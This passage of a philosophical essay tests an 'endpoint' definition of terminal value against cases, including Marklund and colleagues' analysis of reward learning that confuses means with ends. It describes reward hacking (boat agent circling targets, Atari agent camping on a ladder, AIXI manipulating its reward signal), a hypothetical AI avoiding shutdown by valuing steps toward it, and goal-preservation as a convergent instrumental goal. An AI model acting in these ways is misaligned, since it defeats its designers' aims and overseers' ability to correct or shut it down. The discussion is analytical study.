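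His claim is more plausible if he means that many goals fall between the two. Another participant said that she writes both for what it achieves and for its own sake. If a person writes for ten hours a week and would still write for four if nobody read the result, the test's result is a matter of degree. The distinction still holds, but a list that put every value under one heading or the other would misdescribe that person.

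Critics also questioned how often strategies turn into values. One pointed out that people never grow to love many jobs, however long they do them for the money. People also come to love some activities after trying them once for no particular reason. The same critic thought Ngo's account fitted some of their own values, mostly ones from childhood. Allport's theory faces the same difficulty, since it has to explain why the sailor came to love the sea when many of his shipmates presumably did not.

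The critic then asked why a mind would have to create new goals when it can work out some small plans directly from the goals it already has. Ngo compared new goals to new employees. A company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture, and he assumes that a mind can't create a goal without making it terminal "in some sense". That assumption looks too strong, because the Sokoban-playing networks dropped their subgoals when a route was blocked and showed no sign of still pursuing them.

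A later post, *managed vs unmanaged agency*, proposes replacing the distinction with one that explains why some subgoals are easy to drop. Suppose someone wants caffeine and decides to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken. The process seeking caffeine should be able to switch to tea without the process seeking coffee still pushing to reach the nearest coffee shop. A goal is "managed" to the extent that the process that created it can redirect it or shut it down, so we could say that a means becomes an end when that process loses this control.

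Human brains may or may not contain separate processes of this kind. A commenter who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience argued that the brain can do only one piece of strategic planning at a time, so although goals compete for attention, no separate planning goes on for a goal that is out of mind. Another participant thought that much more goes on in the background, and described being pulled one way by tiredness and another by dread of the next day. The coffee drinker needs to be able to give up the coffee in both cases, and the proposal could describe one planner switching between goals or several planners interacting.

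Ngo also thinks the growth of new values is good. He contrasts it with a picture he associates with Bostrom, in which an agent first gathers resources and then uses them to get whatever it wanted all along. In Ngo's alternative, people develop their values while gathering resources, and end up with richer goals that satisfy the original ones and go far beyond them.

A critic replied with the example of a small research nonprofit that grows into a huge corporation. It too acquires new goals, such as profit, good publicity and beating its rivals. If its founders could press a button that prevented this without any downside and kept all the resources for their original purpose, the critic asked, shouldn't they press it?

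By their original values, people should press the button, but those whose values have already changed may disagree. Someone who befriends a colleague only to get a promotion would have a reason to press it on the first day if the friendship might later compete with his career. Ten years later, he may value the friendship more than any promotion and would refuse to return to his original values.

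## Testing the endpoint definition of terminal value

The man who befriended a colleague to get a promotion came to value the friendship for its own sake. On the endpoint view, we should be able to say exactly what has changed. V is a system's terminal value if and only if:

1. the system steers toward V, and
2. it does not steer toward V as a way to something further.

At the start, the friendship met the first clause but not the second. It now meets both.

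### If V no longer led on

Watching a system in its usual circumstances seldom settles the second clause. A commenter on *Optimization* noted how hard it is to tell terminal from instrumental optimisation that way. An example from the post illustrates the difficulty. If we found alien machinery with superconducting cables that carried large currents, we could tell that something had steered toward moving electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

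To find out whether V is a terminal value, we have to ask whether the system would still steer toward V if V no longer led to anything else. Suppose aliens maintain cables that lead to machines. If they would let the cables decay once the machines were gone, the cables were only a means.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case for shared instrumental goals needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and it considers accounts based on probability and on fit. The second clause needs such an account too, to explain what "leading on" involves. On a simple probabilistic account, having the car keys promotes getting chocolate if it makes getting chocolate more likely. An earthquake could break this link by destroying the chocolate, so that the keys no longer help, or a neighbour could break it by bringing some round, so that the shopper no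 longer needs them. Someone who wants the keys only for the chocolate will put them down in either case.

The test needs some care in other respects:

- The system must have a chance to respond. A shopper who hasn't heard about the earthquake will still pick up the keys, and so may one who drives to the shop out of habit. Outcome-devaluation experiments face the same difficulty.
- We have to break every link. The keys may also open the front door, in which case the shopper will hold on to them for that.
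- Some things are both means and ends. Taken literally, the second clause excludes writing for someone who would write less, but not stop, without readers. We should read it as "not *only* as a way to something further".

### Whether a process without subgoals can fail

If steering toward V "as a way to" something required representing V as a means, a process without subgoals would always satisfy the second clause, and everything it reliably passed through would be a terminal value. In Yudkowsky's story about an event C that has to happen, the earlier events A and B would be terminal values alongside C. Animals that like sugar would likewise be a terminal value of natural selection.

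The counterfactual reading avoids this. If B stopped leading to C, the device would no longer produce B, and C would happen by some other route. If eating sugar stopped leading to offspring, selection would stop favouring the taste for it. B and eating sugar are both means on this reading, although nothing represents them as means. So a process without subgoals can fail the test for its waypoints and still pass it for its endpoint.

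The test can also correct a mistaken guess about what a waypoint is for. In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, selection favoured the simpler logic functions because they led to faster copying, not because they led to EQU.

The question stops making sense at the end of the chain. Fitness is defined by its connection with reproduction, so we can't ask whether selection would still favour fitter organisms without that connection. When two things are linked by definition, it is better to treat them as one endpoint with two descriptions.

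### Learning a means as an end

Some AI systems learn what people want from their choices, but those choices often don't reveal whether people want something as a means or an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

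To find out how much harm this confusion can do, they construct an environment with three states. The agent can choose to move or stay:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to move, it reaches the next state with a small probability ε, and otherwise remains where it is.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

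The aim is the highest average reward over an unlimited future, and the best policy is always to move. A round trip takes an average of 1/ε steps in the common state and one step in each of the other two, and earns M − 1 in total. Its average reward per step is therefore

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2) = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/98, so a round trip takes 100 steps and the average is 0.19. Now suppose the agent learns a slightly wrong reward function, or proxy, that gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, or 1, instead of −1.

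| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps making round trips | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there forever, which earns it the lowest possible true reward. The proxy still rewards the terminal goal 20 times as much as the instrumental goal, but the agent can collect the terminal reward only once in 100 steps, while it can collect the instrumental reward at every step.

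With this proxy, staying put is best only if the wait is long enough, which requires ε to be below 1/19. Marklund and colleagues use an ε of 1/15 in the diagrams of their example. A round trip would then take 17 steps and earn 21 under the proxy, an average of 1.24 per step, so an agent with the M/20 proxy would still behave correctly.

They define a degree of conflation, β, for proxies that mix reward with value. Up to a change of scale and a constant, such a proxy equals

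(1 − β) × reward + β × value

Value here means how much more total reward the agent can expect from a state than from an average stretch of the same length. In our example, with the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.62 and the terminal goal 19.81. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward but almost the highest value, so giving value even a small weight in the proxy makes the instrumental goal attractive. When that weight, β, is 0.1, its proxy reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.62 = 0.96. The agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal once β is above about 0.06.

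Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the degree of conflation, the agent ends up with an average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

### How reward learning causes the confusion

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a now common way to learn a reward function, in which people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The algorithm fits a reward function to these choices, on the assumption that people are more likely to prefer the clip with more reward.

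But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. Suppose the agent stays in the common state in one clip and reaches the instrumental goal in the other. Someone who knows what comes next will prefer the second clip, even though the instrumental goal itself has a lower reward than the common state. The algorithm can fit this choice only by assigning the instrumental goal the higher reward.

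Marklund and colleagues show that reward and value can be completely conflated. The learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant if people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, each comparison involves two single steps from the same state, the comparisons connect all the states, and there is unlimited data. In our example, the agent would earn 18.62 per step by staying at the instrumental goal, compared with (18.62 + 19.81)/100 = 0.38 by making round trips. It would stay there even if M were only a little above 1. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can have the same result.

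The proofs about harm apply only to the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can often visit states with high value and poor rewards. They acknowledge that real reward functions probably won't fit their definition of conflation exactly, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

Some evidence comes from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. To finish a level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned function rewarded that position. It could collect this reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

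Suppose a person's terminal goal is for an AI to shut down, and the AI learns to value steps toward shutdown for their own sake. It might keep taking such steps and never finish, since shutting down would end the rewards. This AI would avoid shutdown because it had learned the wrong goal from someone who wanted it off, whereas people usually worry that an AI will avoid shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve its goal.

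Rewarding progress often helps an agent learn faster. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a way to add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. A reward for a means causes harm when it competes with the end.

The second clause distinguishes the person from the agent in the three-state example. If someone blocked the way from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal, the person would lose interest in the instrumental goal, but the agent would stay there. Alice's assistant could use the same test by asking whether she would still choose the vegetables if the ice cream were just as healthy.

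### A ball and a thermostat

A ball in a bowl doesn't roll to the bottom as a means to anything further, so whether it meets the definition depends on the first clause. It passes on Flint's account, as a weak optimising system. It fails on Yudkowsky's description-length test, the more sensible result, because "it rolls downhill" already predicts where the ball will stop.

A thermostat seems a better candidate, since it turns on the heating when someone opens a window and the room cools. But if we hold a hot cup of tea against the sensor of a thermostat set to 20°C, it turns the heating off, even as the room gets colder. Warming the room was only a way to warm the sensor, so the second clause excludes the temperature of the room. If the thermostat has a terminal value, it is a sensor at 20°C. AIXI is similar with respect to its reward signal, except that it would look for ways to manipulate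 the signal directly.

The first clause of the definition determines whether the thermostat has a terminal value at all. The thermostat is at best a borderline case, because describing its behaviour ("the heating comes on below 20°C") takes about as few words as any description of its goal.

### A chess program that counts pieces

The wiki's chess program, which maximises the value of its pieces three turns ahead, looks much like a player who wants to win. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) notes that even a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will try to build up an advantage in pieces or position on her way to winning. We could make the same prediction about the program when it plays weak opponents.

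To distinguish the grandmaster's terminal value from the program's, we can offer each a rook whose capture allows checkmate on the fourth turn. The grandmaster leaves the rook alone because she wants pieces only as a way to win. The program takes it because it doesn't search that far ahead. This doesn't settle what the program is steering toward, since a player who wanted to win might also miss the threat. But if the checkmate comes on the second turn, where the program's search does find it, the program will still take the rook because its code counts only pieces.

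The second clause therefore excludes pieces as the grandmaster's terminal value but not as the program's. The first clause excludes winning as the program's terminal value, because the program won't change course to win when another move would give it a better piece count. Without the first clause, winning would count as a terminal value, since the program doesn't pursue it for the sake of anything else. Any other reliable side effect would also count, such as the healthy bank balance that Filan's liver helps him maintain by keeping him alive.

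The wiki was therefore wrong to attribute an "implicit terminal value" of winning to the program, though winning may have been the terminal value of the process that developed it. If a programmer tried many ways of scoring positions and kept the one that won most often, that process steered toward winning, and counting pieces was a means to it.

### The diamond and the wrong box

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay about what task to give a powerful AI, describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

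If we looked only at where Fred was heading, we would conclude that his terminal value was an empty box. The second clause excludes this, because he would lose interest in box A if he knew it was empty. For the diamond to meet the first clause, steering has to include what Fred would do with accurate information. If we open the boxes, he will take whichever one has the diamond, even if we move it.

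However, the endpoint definition concerns what Fred values now, so it makes sense to correct only his beliefs about what leads to what. With enough education and reflection, he might come to want things he would not recognise today. Yudkowsky includes some of this in a person's volition, at what he calls a greater "distance" from the actual decision.

Even then, there may be no answer. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred refuses to consider that he might be wrong about the box or to discuss what should happen if he is, but would be indignant to find it empty. He calls this "muddle". Another example is a person who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't. Neither outcome satisfies him, so he has no endpoint regarding bananas, and the first clause of the definition fails.

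### Keeping a promise

A person may keep a promise without caring about any state of the world that results. Suppose Nora has promised to return a book today, and she learns that if she breaks her promise, five other people will keep theirs. If she were steering toward a world with as many kept promises as possible, she would break hers, but she returns the book. She also doesn't make extra promises just so she can keep them.

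*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats cases like this as a reason to stop thinking of values only as things to promote. It says people can act for the sake of a value in ways that reflect the value's structure, without their actions being means to an end.

Nora easily meets the second clause, since she would return the book even if its owner had forgotten about it and nothing would come of returning it. Whether she meets the first clause depends on what can count as an endpoint. "Nora keeps the promises she has made" describes a history instead of a final state, but it qualifies on the description-length test because it is short and predicts what she does.

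But this endpoint refers to Nora's own actions, which MacDermott and colleagues exclude from their utility functions. If we include such actions, steering the world toward an endpoint may mean no more than following a rule. So the definition can cover Nora, but we learn less about her from it than we do about Fred.

### A tool with its maker's purpose

A hammer doesn't steer toward anything, so it fails the first clause, whatever the carpenter wants from it. Tools that act on their own are harder to classify. Marklund and colleagues recall a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. Its designers wanted the boat to finish laps quickly, but they rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap.

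The first clause decides this case too. The agent steered toward hitting targets and away from finishing, so finishing was its designers' aim but not its own. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist that went wrong in a similar way. It earned rewards for getting closer to its goal and learned to circle it indefinitely.

The definition's answer depends on which system we mean, and it changes if we include the designers. If they see the boat going in circles, they will change the rewards until it finishes laps. The designers and the boat together therefore steer toward finishing laps, much as Flint's builders and their half-finished house together recover from the loss of a wall.

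### Minds whose ends change

A person may love the sea at twenty but not at fifty. In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist asked in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* why people expect advanced AI to have a fixed goal that everything else in its mind serves, when human minds don't seem to work that way.

The endpoint view can deal with such minds most simply by specifying a system's terminal value at a particular time. We can then predict less, because knowing a person's endpoint at twenty helps little in predicting what they will do at fifty. A deeper endpoint that explains the changes, such as "whatever I would value after thinking about it", would shorten the description of the person's life only if we could say in advance where the thinking will lead. Some minds may have no lifelong terminal value, just as the side-blotched lizards have no final mix of throat colours.

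An agent that can change its own goals might stop doing so once it has a goal it would protect. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal-preservation among the instrumental goals that many agents would share. An agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if its future versions still pursue it. The review allows for exceptions, especially when other agents respond to what the agent's goals are.

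Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. They argue that an agent which drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards.

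On one view, means-rationality only requires an agent's ends, beliefs and intentions to fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, an agent who violates this requirement can satisfy it by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. The last option seems less rational than the other two.

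A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic says that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it.

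The paper anticipates this objection and replies that means-rationality doesn't forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal one will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic answers that someone is irrational about means if they don't take the necessary means, whether or not they ever fail at a goal they still have. The critic seems right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue. Southan concedes in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and is usually rational. He claims only that dropping it is not irrational.

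Sergio Tenenbaum's theory offers another way to criticise Marian. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, he treats an action like baking a cake as extended over time, with gaps in which the baker does other things. He also holds that whether someone is rational over a period doesn't depend only on whether they are rational at each moment in it. Marian could then be irrational over the two days even if she didn't go wrong at any single moment.

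Other commenters thought the dispute depended on how an agent judges the future. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for two days. After the first day, it could switch to a goal of making cakes, and it can make 30 cakes a day.

| How the agent scores the future | Keep making paperclips | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| By the goal it has on each day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
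| By the first day only | 10 | 10 |

The first agent keeps its goal, the second switches, and the third has no preference. As one commenter pointed out, the second agent would want to give itself the easiest goal possible. On the endpoint view, it steers toward a high score, as measured by whatever goal it has at the time. Paperclips were never its terminal value, because they are only a way to get that score and so fail the second clause.

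Southan replied that his argument doesn't depend on any of these designs. An agent could judge the future by its present goal, he suggested, and still regard failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that goal. On the endpoint view, such an agent steers toward a conditional end. If Marian steers toward a blue wall, she will press the button, just as she would buy more paint if she ran out. If she would buy the paint but not press the button, she steers toward a blue wall *provided that she still wants one*, and losing the goal doesn't frustrate that end. Both ends are possible, so the definition doesn't require a system to protect its terminal value. To learn which end a system has, an observer should find out what it would do about a threat to its goal.

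### Whether an endpoint gives anyone a reason

Some critics will say that the endpoint definition isn't about values, because values give reasons. If Nora values a friendship, she has a reason to call her friend, and her friend may fairly complain if she never does. Natural selection may steer toward inclusive fitness, but that gives nobody a reason to have more children.

Even an end that someone consciously holds may not give them a reason to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) considers a madman whose strongest intrinsic desire is for nuclear war. On theories that base reasons on what is valuable, it is presumably false that he ought to intend the means to that end. Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality*, also denies that having an end is itself a reason to pursue it, though he thinks having worthwhile ends can affect people's reasons. If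 so, the objection applies to the ordinary psychological sense of "terminal value" as well as to the endpoint view.

A defender can reply that the definition only identifies what a system steers toward for its own sake, and leaves open whether that is worth pursuing.

The reply is sound, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the definition. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. The second clause could expose this, because Fred would still want Steve dead if Steve stopped hurting people. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The endpoint definition can't exclude it on those grounds, because Fred is steering toward Steve's death whether or not he approves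 of his motive. Someone who wanted to help Fred would need to know which of his ends he endorses, and they couldn't learn that from the definition.

Someone who wanted to protect Steve would find it more useful. Persuading Fred that Steve had reformed would not be enough, because Steve's behaviour was never Fred's reason, and taking away Fred's knife would only make him look for another weapon.
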